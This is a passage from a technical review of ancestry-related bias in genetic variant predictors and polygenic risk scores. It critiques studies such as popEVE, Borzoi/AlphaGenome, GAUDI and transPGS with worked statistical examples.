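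The Matthews correlation coefficient combines the counts of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives into one number, which is 1 for a perfect tool and 0 for chance. With InterVar's labels, the coefficient was higher for the African variants, even though sensitivity was lower. This doesn't show that the tools worked better for those variants, because the coefficient also depends on the share of harmful variants in the test, which was 0.41% in the African set and 0.16% in the European set. A tool with a sensitivity of 70% and a false-positive rate of 20% in both sets would have a coefficient of 0.08 in the African set and 0.05 in the European set.

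Some of the largest gaps occur in tools that compare protein sequences across species and do not train on clinical labels, which suggests that clinical training is not the only cause of bias. Among the variants InterVar labels harmful, PROVEAN detected 62% of the African ones and 80% of the European ones, and MutationAssessor detected 69% and 87%. Both gaps exceed the margin of error for a single tool, but they are among the largest of 54 gaps, and chance tends to inflate the extremes.

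Zhou and colleagues recommend partly different sets of tools for African and European patients. They chose these tools using fewer than 160 harmful African variants, so the selection needs testing on new variants before a laboratory adopts it.

### Allele frequency as a confounder

Variants that cause severe disease tend to be rare, because people who carry them have fewer children on average. As expected, *varCADD* (2025) notes that scores from CADD, a widely used predictor, correlate with allele frequency. Predictors also distinguish harmful from harmless variants better when the variants are very rare. Hoffing and colleagues found that AUC fell sharply as frequency rose.

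A difference in allele frequencies can therefore look like a difference in how well a tool works for two groups. In this invented example, the tool is equally accurate for both groups at each frequency:

| | Correct on very rare variants | Correct on less rare variants | Very rare variants as a share of the test set | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 95% | 80% | 80% | 92% |
| Group B | 95% | 80% | 40% | 86% |

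For group A, the total is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 80% = 92%. For group B, it is 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 80% = 86%. The six-point gap comes entirely from the mix of variants.

The overall result can even favor the wrong group. If the tool were right on 96% of group B's very rare variants and 81% of its less rare ones, it would be more accurate for group B at both frequencies, but its overall accuracy for group B would still be only 87%. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

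Hoffing and colleagues tested whether allele frequency explains the ancestry gaps in real predictors. They collected harmful and harmless missense variants with a frequency below 1% in every ancestry group from ClinVar and the Human Gene Mutation Database. They removed variants that the tools had trained on, then assigned each remaining variant to every ancestry group in which gnomAD had recorded it. They calculated the AUCs of REVEL, MutPred2 and AlphaMissense for each group, first with all variants pooled and then within bins of similar frequency.

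When the variants were pooled, nearly all 15 comparisons between Europeans and another group were statistically significant. Within frequency bins, only 5 of 42 were significant after a Bonferroni correction, and the differences were small. The researchers attribute the pooled gaps mainly to sample size. Because gnomAD has far more Europeans, it includes many more of their very rare variants, which are easier to classify. Their conclusion fits the small gaps that De Paolis Kaluza and colleagues found for MutPred2 after correcting for biased labels.

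### Limits of the comparison by frequency

Hoffing and colleagues interpret their result as an absence of ancestry-specific effects, but they did not test for equivalence. Dividing the variants into bins leaves fewer in each, especially for small groups, so some of the 37 non-significant comparisons may be inconclusive. A variant seen in both Europeans and Africans counts in both groups, which makes the groups' results more alike. The analysis excludes variants that gnomAD has never recorded, although a laboratory may have little evidence about these besides a prediction.

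The bins are also less reliable for small groups. The lowest frequency a database can record for a group is one copy among all the chromosomes sampled from that group. In gnomAD, this is about 0.8 per million for non-Finnish Europeans, 13 per million for the African/African American group and 165 per million for the Middle Eastern group. A variant with a true frequency of 1 per million that turns up once in the Middle Eastern group would be binned with variants 165 times as common. Hoffing and colleagues acknowledge that wrong frequencies could affect their AUCs.

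AUC also misses some kinds of bias because it depends only on ranking. If a tool added the same amount to the score of every African variant, the AUC for that group would stay the same, but more variants would cross a fixed cut-off and count as evidence of harm. The AUC comparison therefore does not rule out the overprediction that Pathak and colleagues reported.

A separate part of Hoffing and colleagues' study provides better evidence on this point. It applied the recommended clinical cut-offs to rare missense variants in 425,978 UK Biobank participants. (The published group sizes sum to 426,941, so the total apparently omits the 963 people in the admixed American group.) The average person had 1.6 to 1.8 variants with strong computational evidence of harm across 4,780 disease genes, depending on ancestry group. If the scores of non-European variants were shifted upward by a large amount,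 those groups should have had more such variants. The averages varied somewhat more at the weaker levels of evidence, from 4.8 to 5.9 variants at the moderate level and from 4.2 to 5.7 at the lowest.

Most of the difference between groups was in variants that the tools classified as harmless or indeterminate. The average person in the African group carried 161 rare missense variants in these genes, compared with 94 in the European group and 90 in the admixed American group. Averaged over the three tools, the number of indeterminate variants per person ranged from 22.3 in the admixed American group to 34.9 in the African group. These counts include only variants found on just one chromosome of a pair, so they leave out most of a man's X chromosome.

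The tools gave indeterminate results for about 22% of each person's rare variants in the African group and 25% in the admixed American group, so by this measure they did slightly better for the African group. But an African patient still has about 13 more unresolved variants, any of which might need follow-up.

A tool's errors on any of a patient's variants can affect that patient, so comparing accuracy only among variants of similar frequency can hide a disparity. Suppose a tool is right on 95% of very rare variants and 80% of other rare variants, and everyone has 40 very rare variants. A European with 94 rare variants in total would have about 13 wrong predictions (2 + 10.8), and an African with 161 would have about 26 (2 + 24.2). The tool would make about twice as many errors for the African, even though its accuracy at each frequency would be the same for both people.

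The pooled AUC from ClinVar does not measure this burden either, because its mix of variants depends on how many people gnomAD sampled from each group. To estimate what patients experience, a tester should weight each frequency bin's results by how many such variants patients in each group carry. The comparison within bins still helps show whether the tool itself scores similar variants differently.

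Unresolved variants are also a problem outside UK Biobank. Dawood, Fayer and colleagues (2024), in *Using multiplexed functional data to reduce variant classification inequities in underrepresented populations*, found that across medical specialties, variants of uncertain significance (VUS) were more common in All of Us participants whose genomes did not resemble European reference samples. They argue for more laboratory testing of variants, partly to provide fairer training data for future predictors.

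### How popEVE uses human variation

*Proteome-wide model for human disease genetics* (Orenbuch, Shearer and colleagues, 2025) introduced popEVE, which uses human data but not allele frequencies. It starts with scores from EVE and ESM-1v, two models trained on protein sequences from many species. These scores indicate how much a variant is likely to damage a protein, but not how much that damage matters for a person's health. popEVE therefore learns, for each protein, how the scores relate to whether anyone in UK Biobank or gnomAD carries the variant. If many people carry variants that look damaging in a protein, popEVE rates damage to that protein as less serious.

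popEVE uses only whether anyone in the database has a variant, so a variant found in one person counts the same as one found in nearly everyone. This makes the model less dependent on allele frequencies, but a group's sample size still affects which variants count as seen. Suppose a variant is on one in 100,000 chromosomes in one population and absent elsewhere. If that population were European, the variant would almost certainly appear among the 420,531 Europeans in Pan-UK Biobank. If it were African, the variant would have only a 12% chance of appearing among the 6,636 people in the African group.

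Missing African variants probably have a limited effect on popEVE's scores, because the model uses human data mainly to compare proteins with one another. The ranking of variants within a protein stays almost the same, so an African variant would not score much higher than similar variants in that protein just because it was missing from the data.

Orenbuch and colleagues report that popEVE's scores for rare variants have similar distributions across the ancestry groups in gnomAD. They also cite an independent analysis that found minimal bias towards European ancestries in popEVE, but significant bias in AlphaMissense, BayesDel and REVEL. The Broad Institute's *New AI model could speed rare disease diagnosis* makes the stronger claim that popEVE did not perform worse in people from underrepresented genetic backgrounds. Similar score distributions do not establish this, because a tool could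 give two groups the same distribution of scores and still misrank more of the harmful variants in one of them.

The paper's main test of overprediction also provides little evidence about ancestry. At a cut-off that identified half of the diagnosed patients with severe developmental disorders, popEVE found an equally severe variant in 11% of UK Biobank participants, compared with 44% for AlphaMissense. This is a large improvement, but most of those participants are European. Repeating the calculation for each ancestry group would show whether popEVE avoids false alarms equally well in all of them.

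### From classification to the patient's report

Patients can receive different results even when a predictor is equally accurate for all of them, because laboratories also need other evidence. *ClinVar Database Evolution and Impact on Potential Pathogenic Germline Variant Reporting* (Kurian, Gornstein and colleagues, 2025) studied 289,547 cancer patients whose tumours the company Foundation Medicine had tested. The company's reports highlight possibly inherited variants in 24 cancer genes so that doctors can order a follow-up test. A variant qualifies only if at least two ClinVar submitters or an expert panel have called it harmful.

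The researchers applied this rule with ClinVar data from March 2022 and March 2024. The number of ClinVar variants in the 24 genes grew by 52%, but the share of tumour tissue samples with a reportable variant rose only from 10.6% to 11.4%. Many of the new entries were VUS. Among new *BRCA1* and *BRCA2* entries classified as harmful, 89% had only one submitter, which was not enough for the variant to be reported.

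| Genetic ancestry group | Samples with a reportable variant, 2024 data | Variants excluded for lack of ClinVar evidence |
|---|---|---|
| European | 11.9% | 33.8% |
| Admixed American | 10.4% | 36.5% |
| South Asian | 9.4% | 40.0% |
| African | 9.4% | 36.3% |

In East Asian patients, 9.9% of samples had a reportable variant. The share of excluded variants fell in every group between the two dates, and the gaps between Europeans and the other groups in the table narrowed slightly.

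Missing evidence in ClinVar probably explains only part of the 2.5-percentage-point gap in reportable variants. If variants from African patients had passed the ClinVar filter at the European rate, the share of their samples with a reportable variant would have risen from 9.4% to only about 9.8%. This rough calculation assumes that excluded variants are as likely to be harmful as those that pass. The rest of the gap could reflect differences in which inherited variants are common, which cancers patients have or who receives a tumour test. The study therefore shows that evidence in ClinVar is unequal, but not that the whole gap consists of missed harmful variants.

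### Borzoi and AlphaGenome in three populations

To test sequence-to-function models, researchers need to know which non-coding variants change gene activity. Few variants have a clinical label for this, so researchers usually look for expression quantitative trait loci (eQTLs), which are variants associated with the activity of a gene. As in a GWAS, many of these variants are only markers for a nearby causal variant.

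*Evaluating sequence-to-function deep learning models for ancestry-stratified regulatory variant effect prediction* (June 2026) tested Borzoi and AlphaGenome with blood samples from 668 people in an Alzheimer's disease study. The participants identified as African American, Caribbean Hispanic or non-Hispanic White. The researchers identified eQTLs separately in each population, then used fine-mapping to estimate the probability that each variant is causal, given its association with the gene's expression and its LD with other variants.

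Before fine-mapping, the models' predictions barely matched the measured associations. The correlation never exceeded 0.14, and even for variants close to the start of a gene, the models predicted the correct direction only 50–55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This doesn't necessarily mean that the models fail on causal variants, since many eQTLs are only markers for them.

For the main comparison, the researchers treated variants with a probability of at least 0.9 as causal. They measured how well the size of each model's prediction separated these from variants with a probability below 0.01 at similar distances from the gene. A harder version used comparison variants with probabilities between 0.01 and 0.9.

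| | African American | Non-Hispanic White | Caribbean Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 224 | 235 | 209 |
| Average number of candidate variants per signal | 21.7 | 43.9 | 53.1 |
| Probable causal variants in the test, Borzoi / AlphaGenome | 72 / 79 | 117 / 130 | 51 / 51 |
| AUC, Borzoi | 0.837 | 0.743 | 0.714 |
| AUC, AlphaGenome | 0.820 | 0.756 | 0.758 |
| AUC in the harder test, Borzoi | 0.779 | 0.694 | 0.649 |
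| AUC in the harder test, AlphaGenome | 0.779 | 0.721 | 0.712 |

Both models separated the African American variants best, even though European data dominate the training resources. Differences in allele frequency did not fully explain the result. The researchers consider fine-mapping resolution the most direct explanation. LD extends over shorter stretches in populations with African ancestry, so fine-mapping could narrow each signal to about 22 candidates, half as many as in the non-Hispanic White group. With fewer candidates, the variants labelled causal are more likely to be causal.

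Cleaner labels can raise the AUC even if the model is no better. Suppose Borzoi separates truly causal variants from the rest with an AUC of 0.85 in both populations. A variant wrongly labelled as causal scores no higher on average than the comparison variants, so it contributes only 0.5. If 95% of the labels are correct in one population and 70% in the other, the measured AUCs are:

0.95 × 0.85 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.833

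0.70 × 0.85 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.745

These are close to the actual results for African Americans and non-Hispanic Whites, although the model in the example works equally well for both.

However, wrong labels may not explain the whole gap. If the fine-mapping probabilities were accurate, at least 90% of the labels would be correct in every population. Mislabeling a tenth of the African American variants would lower Borzoi's AUC only from 0.837 to about 0.80. The rest of the gap would have to come from overconfident probabilities, harder comparison variants or a different mix of causal variants. Some evidence for a different mix comes from a larger set of variants with a probability of at least 0.5, where about 70% of the African American variants were in accessible DNA, compared with 55% of the non-Hispanic White ones. Variants in accessible DNA may be easier for these models to score.

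There are also few variants. If the 72 and 117 variants are treated as random samples, Borzoi's gap of 0.094 has a margin of error of about 0.08. The published confidence intervals are narrower, but they leave out the uncertainty in finding and fine-mapping the eQTLs. The groups ranked differently on another measure. For probable causal variants closest to the start of a gene, AlphaGenome's predictions correlated with the measured effects at 0.80 in the non-Hispanic White group and 0.75 in the African American group.

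The results therefore do not show that Borzoi or AlphaGenome works better for African Americans, or that either model works equally well for everyone. They come from one tissue in older adults, and the analysis adjusted for sex but did not compare women and men. A fairer test would use variants with effects measured directly in a laboratory, so that label quality did not depend on LD.

The DNA surrounding a variant may also affect its predicted effect. Both models usually score a variant by inserting it into the reference genome, but people carry it alongside other variants. In *Genetic background shapes AI-predicted variant effects*, Schilder, Liu and colleagues (2026) scored variants in thousands of human genomes from around the world and found that the predictions varied substantially with the genetic background. Averaging the scores across genomes improved their agreement with most of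 95 existing annotations (about 96% of them for Flashzoi, a faster version of Borzoi). Some of those annotations are themselves predictions, including AlphaMissense scores, so closer agreement with them is only indirect evidence of accuracy. A tester comparing populations could score each variant in the genomes of people who carry it and check whether the gap between populations changes.

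## Correcting the gap by changing the model

When a model predicts poorly for an underrepresented group, developers can sometimes narrow the gap by changing how the model learns from existing data. Rescaling a finished score is not enough, because it leaves the ranking of people within each group unchanged. Developers first need to know how similar the genetic effects are in the underrepresented group and a larger one. Data from the larger group can make estimates for the smaller one more precise, but can also bias them if the effects differ.

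### Pooled models, separate models and transfer learning

*Data Representation Bias and Conditional Distribution Shift Drive Predictive Performance Disparities* (Kumar and Cui, 2026) used simulated data to compare three ways of training on two groups of unequal size. Pooled training fits one model to both groups together, and separate training fits a different model to each group. Transfer learning trains a model on the large group, then adjusts its weights using the small one.

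Each of the researchers' main datasets had 3,000 variants and 100,000 people from two groups. One group was European, and the other was African, admixed American, East Asian or South Asian. The researchers varied the non-European share from 10% to 50%, and the correlation between the two groups' effect sizes, ρ, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). They trained a neural network on three quarters of the people, calculated R² for each group in the remaining quarter, and took the median of 40 runs.

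| Strategy | What improves accuracy in the smaller group | Where the R² gap was at least 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled model | A larger share of the data or more similar effects | Shares of 10–40%, with ρ from 0 to 0.8 |
| Separate models | A larger share of the data | Shares of 10–40%, at every ρ |
| Transfer learning | A larger share of the data or more similar effects | Smaller gaps than the other two throughout these ranges |

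Transfer learning gave the smaller group the best predictions under most conditions. When that group was small, transfer learning had its largest advantage over the pooled model if the group's effects differed greatly from the European ones, and its largest advantage over separate models if the effects were similar, since a separate model doesn't use the European data. When the effects were identical, the pooled model left almost no gap. Accuracy in Europeans varied by less than 10% with either the pooled or the separate models, probably because there were always at least 50,000 Europeans.

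The choice between pooling and separating follows from the same arithmetic as for women and men. Suppose a variant's true effects in the two groups differ by d, the smaller group's share of the data is λ, and the pooled estimate has a standard error of s. For the smaller group, the expected squared errors of a simple linear weight are:

pooled: (1 − λ)²d² + s²

separate: s²/λ

Pooling is better when d is less than s/√(λ(1 − λ)). This limit is 2s when the groups are equal in size and 3.3s when the smaller group supplies 10% of the data. A smaller group's effects therefore have to differ more before a separate model is worthwhile.

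### What the simulation leaves open

Allele frequencies differ more between Europeans and Africans than between Europeans and the other three groups, yet the simulation gave similar results for all four pairs. Kumar and Cui conclude that allele-frequency differences have a limited effect. But every variant in their simulated data was causal, and the model received all of them. The simulated score had no markers, so differences in linkage disequilibrium (LD) could not reduce its accuracy, and there was no discovery step that could miss variants that are rare in Europeans.

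Kumar and Cui made this choice so that they could vary allele frequencies and effect sizes independently. But real scores consist mostly of markers, and differences in LD and allele frequency together appear to explain most of the loss of accuracy in people of African ancestry. The simulation therefore cannot show how much allele frequency matters in a real score.

A marker's effect depends on LD, so the correlation between two groups' marker effects can also be well below the correlation between their causal effects. Even when a developer expects ρ to be close to 1, pooling may then perform as poorly as it did in the simulation at a much lower ρ.

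To check their results, Kumar and Cui compared 16 versions of the experiment and found an average correlation of 0.94 between the versions' accuracy figures. This supports the general pattern, but a correlation does not measure differences in level. If every R² in the African experiment had been 0.05 lower, the correlation would have been the same.

### Joint scoring with PRS-CSx

PRS-CSx estimates variant effects for several populations at once. Its inputs are the GWAS results from each population and, as *Polygenic Risk Scores in Alzheimer’s Disease* explains, an LD panel for each. The method starts from the assumption that most variants have little or no effect and a few have larger ones. In simplified form, it treats the effect of variant j in population k as a draw from a bell curve:

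βⱼₖ ~ Normal(0, ψⱼ × scale for population k)

The value ψⱼ is the same in every population, but the variant's effects can differ. If the combined data contain evidence that the variant has an effect in at least one population, ψⱼ is large and the method shrinks its estimated effects only a little. Otherwise, ψⱼ is small and the method shrinks the estimates toward zero in every population.

For example, suppose a small African GWAS estimates an effect of 0.10 with a standard error of 0.05. The shrunken estimate is:

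0.10 × v/(v + 0.05²)

Here v is the variance of the bell curve. If the European data suggest the variant is important, v might be 0.01, and the estimate falls only to 0.08. If they suggest it does nothing, v might be 0.0001, and the estimate falls to 0.004. The European data help us decide whether to believe the African result, but they don't set the size of the African effect.

The method also uses each population's LD to divide an association among neighbouring variants, which is easier in African data because linked stretches are shorter. PRS-CSx produces a set of weights for each population, and developers usually combine the scores in whatever proportions predict best in a separate sample from the target group. Krieger says the main advantage is that developers don't have to choose between a very large dataset from the wrong population and a small one from the right one.

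### A multi-ancestry score for Alzheimer's disease

A joint method is not always the best way to combine GWAS. Kurniansyah, Tasaki and colleagues (2025), in *A multi-ancestry polygenic risk score for Alzheimer disease*, compared PRS-CSx with several alternatives on GWAS of European, African American and East Asian people. They got the best result from a simpler approach, building a score from each GWAS with PRS-CS, the single-population version of PRS-CSx, and adding the scores together using weights from another dataset. They left out the region around *APOE*, the gene with the strongest known effect on Alzheimer's risk, and included *APOE* status in the model separately.

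The researchers tested the score in the Alzheimer's Disease Sequencing Project. The group sizes below include some people the researchers later removed because their diagnosis, age or sex was missing. The last column estimates the AUC from the odds ratio (OR) as AUC ≈ Φ(ln OR/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This estimate assumes that scores follow bell curves of equal width in people with and without the disease.

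| Ancestry group | People | Odds ratio per standard deviation of the score (95% interval) | Approximate AUC of the score alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| European | 16,840 | 1.52 (1.44–1.60) | 0.62 |
| Caribbean Hispanic | 5,317 | 1.34 (1.22–1.46) | 0.58 |
| African American | 6,532 | 1.21 (1.11–1.32) | 0.55 |
| Native American Hispanic | 4,722 | 1.14 (1.02–1.27) | 0.54 |
| South Asian | 2,772 | Not significant | – |
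| East Asian | 178 | Not significant | – |

The study also gives AUCs of 0.69 to 0.77 for the first four groups, but these come from models that include *APOE* status, so they overstate what the score contributes.

The headline of AZoLifeSciences' *Scientists Build a Genetic Score for Alzheimer’s Disease that Works Across Ancestries* (2026), which reported the study's publication in *Nature Genetics*, overstates the result. The score predicts disease in four groups but adds very little in two of them. The researchers attribute the missing associations in South and East Asians to small samples. This explanation is convincing for the 178 East Asians, but the South Asian group is more than half the size of the Caribbean Hispanic group, so it works there only if few South Asians had a diagnosis.

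Among the underrepresented groups, Kurniansyah and colleagues' score predicted better than older ones in African Americans and Caribbean Hispanics, but an older score did better in Native American Hispanics. These comparisons may slightly favor the new score, because the researchers chose their scoring method by its performance in the same dataset. Results from other cohorts are more reliable. The odds ratio was 1.35 (1.05–1.73) among 897 African Americans in Chicago and 1.65 (1.17–2.34) among 425 South Koreans, where the new score also beat the older ones.

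In the Framingham Heart Study, whose participants have European ancestry, the score significantly predicted Alzheimer's in women (odds ratio 1.42) but not in men (1.15). This does not establish a sex difference, because a Z test for the difference, calculated from the published intervals, gives about 1.65, below the usual cut-off of 1.96. The larger sequencing dataset also showed similar results in women and men in almost every group.

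Relative gains can also make a modest improvement sound large. *Multi-trait polygenic risk scores improve genomic prediction of atrial fibrillation* combined scores for several traits and raised R² by 71% in South Asians, 56% in people of African ancestry and 34% in admixed Americans. The AUC in the African group was still only 0.57, compared with 0.65 to 0.68 in Europeans and East Asians.

### Separate effects for each ancestral segment

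Methods that assign a whole person to one population don't suit people whose chromosomes combine segments from several. Sun, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *Improving polygenic risk prediction in admixed populations by explicitly modeling ancestral-differential effects*, developed GAUDI for people of mixed ancestry. It first uses local ancestry inference to label each segment of a person's chromosomes. An allele can then have one effect on African-like segments and another on European-like segments:

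trait = Σ [β(African)ⱼ × copies on African-like segments + β(European)ⱼ × copies on European-like segments] + everything else

Someone with one copy on each kind of segment gets the sum of the two effects. If the effects are equal, the formula becomes an ordinary polygenic score.

This doubles the number of effects to estimate, so GAUDI adds two penalties to the prediction error. In simplified form, it minimizes:

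squared error + λ₁ × Σ (|β(African)ⱼ| + |β(European)ⱼ|) + λ₂ × Σ |β(African)ⱼ − β(European)ⱼ|

The first penalty removes variants that contribute little. The second makes the two effects equal unless there is good evidence that they differ, so the model can estimate a shared effect from both kinds of segment. GAUDI considers only variants that pass a GWAS significance threshold, removes those in strong LD with each other, and chooses the strength of the penalties by testing predictions on held-out people.

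Sun and colleagues measured GAUDI's accuracy directly in an underrepresented group, 6,734 African American women in the Women's Health Initiative. They trained on four fifths of the women and tested on the rest, about 1,350 at a time. For white blood cell count, GAUDI's R² was 64% higher than that of PRS-CSx, even though GAUDI used an average of 65 variants and PRS-CSx used more than 500,000. For C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation, GAUDI explained 1–3% of the variation and the other methods explained less than 1%.

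White blood cell count is an unusually favourable trait for this method because the Duffy-null variant explains 7% of its variation among African Americans and is almost absent in Europeans. For seven of the nine quantitative traits tested, including blood pressure and body mass index, no method's score had an R² clearly above zero. PRS-CSx was also at a disadvantage because the European GWAS in this comparison had only 5,681 people.

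Sun and colleagues simulated 3,920 African Americans and 48,000 Europeans. When heritability was low and many variants contributed to the trait, a method that applied European GWAS results to the European-like segments sometimes predicted better than GAUDI, with an R² 0.04 higher in one setting. GAUDI is therefore most promising for traits with a few large effects that differ by ancestry. Its results in women still need to be tested in men.

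### Adjusting a European model for a smaller group

Transfer learning uses the European effects as a starting point. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Polygenic prediction for underrepresented populations through transfer learning by utilizing genetic similarity*, introduced a version called transPGS. It describes the effects in the smaller group as:

β = ωb + δ

Here b is the set of European effects, ω is a single number that scales them all, and δ is a separate correction for each variant. The method first estimates b from the European data, then uses the smaller group's data to estimate ω and δ, assuming that most corrections are small.

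Suppose a variant's European effect is 0.10 and ω is 0.8, so the starting value is 0.08. The estimate from the smaller group's own data is 0.02, with a standard error of 0.05. If corrections are typically about 0.02 in size, the final estimate is 0.072, close to the starting value. If the group were large enough to reduce the standard error to 0.01, the final estimate would fall to 0.032, because the group's own data would get more weight.

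Zhu and colleagues tested transPGS on seven quantitative traits in UK Biobank participants of African and Chinese ancestry. They also tested it on three diseases in UK Biobank's African group and in African and East Asian patients from GERA, a Californian health study. Each time, they trained on 80% of the smaller group and tested on the other 20%. The table compares transPGS with a score trained only on the smaller group.

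| Group and outcomes | People or cases in the group | Average relative gain |
|---|---|---|
| African (UK Biobank), seven traits | 6,637–7,614 people | 19.7% in R² |
| Chinese (UK Biobank), seven traits | 1,302–1,500 people | 38.6% in R² |
| African (UK Biobank), three diseases | 663–1,343 cases | 0.2% in AUC |
| African (GERA), three diseases | 690–1,173 cases | 0.6% in AUC |
| East Asian (GERA), three diseases | 805–816 cases | 0.8% in AUC |

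The method clearly helped with quantitative traits, but the percentage gains are hard to interpret because R² includes the variance explained by covariates such as age. For HDL cholesterol in the African group, R² was 0.166 with the covariates alone, 0.169 with the covariates and the ordinary score, and 0.192 with the covariates and transPGS. Total R² was therefore 14% higher with transPGS than with the ordinary score, but the score's contribution beyond the covariates rose from 0.003 to 0.026.

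The gains for diseases were too small to matter much. In UK Biobank's African group, adding a genetic score to the covariates lowered the AUC for type 2 diabetes from 0.670 to 0.642 with the ordinary score and 0.644 with transPGS. Each test set had only about 130 to 270 cases, so a change of a few thousandths in the AUC could easily be due to chance.

Neural networks can use the same strategy without an explicit formula for how the effects are related. Kumar and Cui first trained a network on Europeans, then continued training on the smaller group with steps one tenth as large, so that the new data would adjust the existing weights without overwriting them. They cite earlier work in which transfer learning improved predictions for underrepresented groups without reducing accuracy in others. This is partly because the developer can keep the original network for Europeans and use the adjusted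 copy only for the smaller group. A clinic must then decide which version to use for a patient whose ancestry lies between the two.

### Reweighting and resampling

A developer can instead keep one shared model and give more weight to each member of the smaller group. Reweighting multiplies their errors by a number above 1 during training. Resampling draws them more often, which has a similar effect. Bonet, Levin and colleagues (2024) combined resampling by population with gradient boosting, a method that adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the earlier ones. They report substantially better predictions in UK Biobank for people of Asian and African ancestry, with accuracy comparable to that in the majority group.

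Neither technique adds information about the smaller group. UK Biobank has height measurements for 361,699 people of European ancestry and 6,178 of African ancestry, according to *Optimal strategies for learning multi-ancestry polygenic scores vary across traits*. To give the two groups equal total weight, each person in the African group would have to count about 59 times. The precision of a weighted estimate depends on the effective sample size:

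effective sample size = (Σ weights)² / Σ (weights²)

With these weights, the effective sample size is about 24,300, so nearly 368,000 people would give the precision of a much smaller study. If genetic effects were the same in both groups, reweighting would only make the estimates noisier. If the effects differed, reweighting would move the score's shared weights closer to the true African effects. The study found that adding people of one ancestry to the training data does not always improve a score for another ancestry, and that the best strategy depends on the trait. Developers should therefore choose the sample weights separately for each trait, by testing on people from the smaller group whom they kept out of training.

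Resampling can also make a test circular. If a developer copies people's records before splitting the data, the same person can appear in both the training set and the test set. Splitting the data first avoids this.

### Adding knowledge about gene networks

*Equitable machine learning counteracts ancestral bias in precision medicine* (2025) introduced PhyloFrame, which makes predictions about cancers from gene activity in tumours instead of adding up inherited risk. If most of the training tumours come from Europeans, an ordinary model may choose genes that are informative mainly in Europeans. PhyloFrame combines the tumour data with outside data on which genes work together (functional networks) and on how genetic variation differs between populations. The model can therefore use evidence about genes that matter in other populations even when the training data include few patients from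 those populations.

The study applied PhyloFrame to breast, thyroid and uterine cancers and validated it in 14 ancestrally diverse datasets. It reports better predictions in all ancestry groups, less overfitting and a substantial improvement in underrepresented groups. It also found that ordinary models did worse for people of African ancestry as those people's genetic distance from the training data increased, and that PhyloFrame reduced this effect.

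Validation in 14 datasets makes it less likely that the gain comes from the peculiarities of one hospital or laboratory. However, the datasets can still contain few patients from a given group with a given cancer, so a tester should check the number of cases for each combination. PhyloFrame was also more likely to select known cancer genes, which the study presents as a strength. This is weaker evidence of fairness, because researchers discovered many of those genes in mostly European patients.

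### Models that treat ancestry as continuous

A model can also use a person's position on the principal component axes directly, without assigning them to a group. *Bridging ancestry gaps in genomic risk prediction with tabular foundation models* (Das and Cui, 2026) tested this idea with TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on many artificial tables. Given a table of people with known outcomes, TabPFN predicts the outcomes of other people without changing its weights, which is called in-context learning.

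Das and Cui first compared the ordinary TabPFN with two conventional methods in All of Us. In 11 comparisons between a large ancestry group and a smaller one, TabPFN had the smallest relative gap in five and the largest in none. If the comparisons were independent and only chance separated the three methods, a given method would have the smallest gap in five or more comparisons about 29% of the time, and the largest gap in none about 1% of the time. The results suggest that TabPFN is less prone to large gaps, but not that it is usually the best choice.

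TabPFN did poorly in simulations where a variant's effect changed with ancestry. Das and Cui generated such effects with a formula in which the correlation between a variant's effects at two points depends on the distance d between them:

correlation = exp(−d²/2ℓ²)

The constant ℓ sets how quickly the effects change with distance. Their correlation is 0.61 at a distance of ℓ and 0.14 at twice that distance, so it declines gradually instead of taking a single value, ρ, between two groups. TabPFN was retrained on 190 artificial tasks based on a more elaborate version of this formula, which also included clusters of people and unequal sample sizes.

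They then tested the retrained model on four heart and blood vessel conditions in All of Us, including left heart failure and thoracic aneurysm. It had a higher AUC than the original TabPFN for all four. This comparison used a mixed cohort of all ancestry groups, so it does not show which groups gained. The published intervals are 60% intervals, which are less than half as wide as ordinary 95% intervals.

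In a second test, the model received examples only from Europeans and made predictions for the mixed cohort. As genetic distance increased, the log of the probability it gave to the correct outcome fell much less than it did for a conventional linear method. But a stable score doesn't necessarily mean accurate predictions. The test set had equal numbers of cases and non-cases, so a model that gave everyone a 50% risk would score −0.69 at every distance without distinguishing cases from non-cases. An AUC for each distance bin would show whether the model still ranked distant people correctly.

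Li and Cui (2026), in *Beyond Discrete Ancestry Groups*, did measure accuracy in an underrepresented group. They used tumour data from The Cancer Genome Atlas to predict whether patients would die, or their cancer would progress, within two years. They ran 18 tasks, one for each combination of three cancers, three kinds of molecular data and the two outcomes. For each patient, their method gives TabPFN the 100 genetically closest patients as examples. It then adds genetically more distant patients whose molecular data resemble those of the first 100, because the closest patients may be too few or too unlike the patient in other ways.

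Among patients of African ancestry, the full method had the highest average AUC in 10 of the 18 tasks. TabPFN with examples only from the African group was best in six, and the version without the more distant patients was best in two. Compared with three conventional methods trained on the African group, the full method had the highest median AUC in 11 tasks, but it was significantly worse than random forest, one of the three, in three tasks.

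Li and Cui also prove that the best possible model given a person's exact position makes no more errors than the best possible model given only their group, because the position includes the information about the group. They acknowledge that the proof does not guarantee better results from a limited sample.

The small number of cases is a serious limitation. One kidney cancer task had 405 patients, 82 of whom had the outcome. About 17% of patients in the whole atlas are not European. If the same were true of the kidney data and all the non-European patients had African ancestry, a test set with a third of the patients would include about 23 with African ancestry, four or five of whom would have the outcome. The AUCs for kidney cancer varied widely between the 30 random splits of the data. Those splits reuse the same patients, so the significance tests probably overstate the evidence.

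The published breast cancer counts also look wrong. By those counts, 397 of 965 patients (41%) died within two years, far too many for breast cancer. The counts may include patients whose follow-up ended early as deaths. If the model trained on those labels, the breast cancer results partly measure how well it predicts the length of follow-up. The papers by Das and Cui, Li and Cui, and Kumar and Cui also share a senior researcher and a university department, so other teams still need to test whether these approaches work.

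### Levelling down

A developer can also close a gap by making predictions worse for the best-served group, which is called levelling down. Suppose a model finds 80% of European cases and 60% of African ones. If the developer programmed it to ignore a random quarter of the European cases it finds, its sensitivity would be 60% in both groups. It would miss 200 more of every 1,000 European cases, and no African patient would benefit.

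Nobody would do this openly, but training a shared model can have a similar result. Take two groups of equal size with the same allele frequencies, causal variants only and plenty of data. A linear score with one weight per variant will settle halfway between the two groups' effects. Compared with a separate model for each group, it keeps this share of the explained variation:

(1 + ρ)/2

Accuracy does not fall when the effects are identical in both groups. If the effects are unrelated, accuracy falls by half in both groups but the gap between them is zero, so an audit that measured only the gap would count this as a success.

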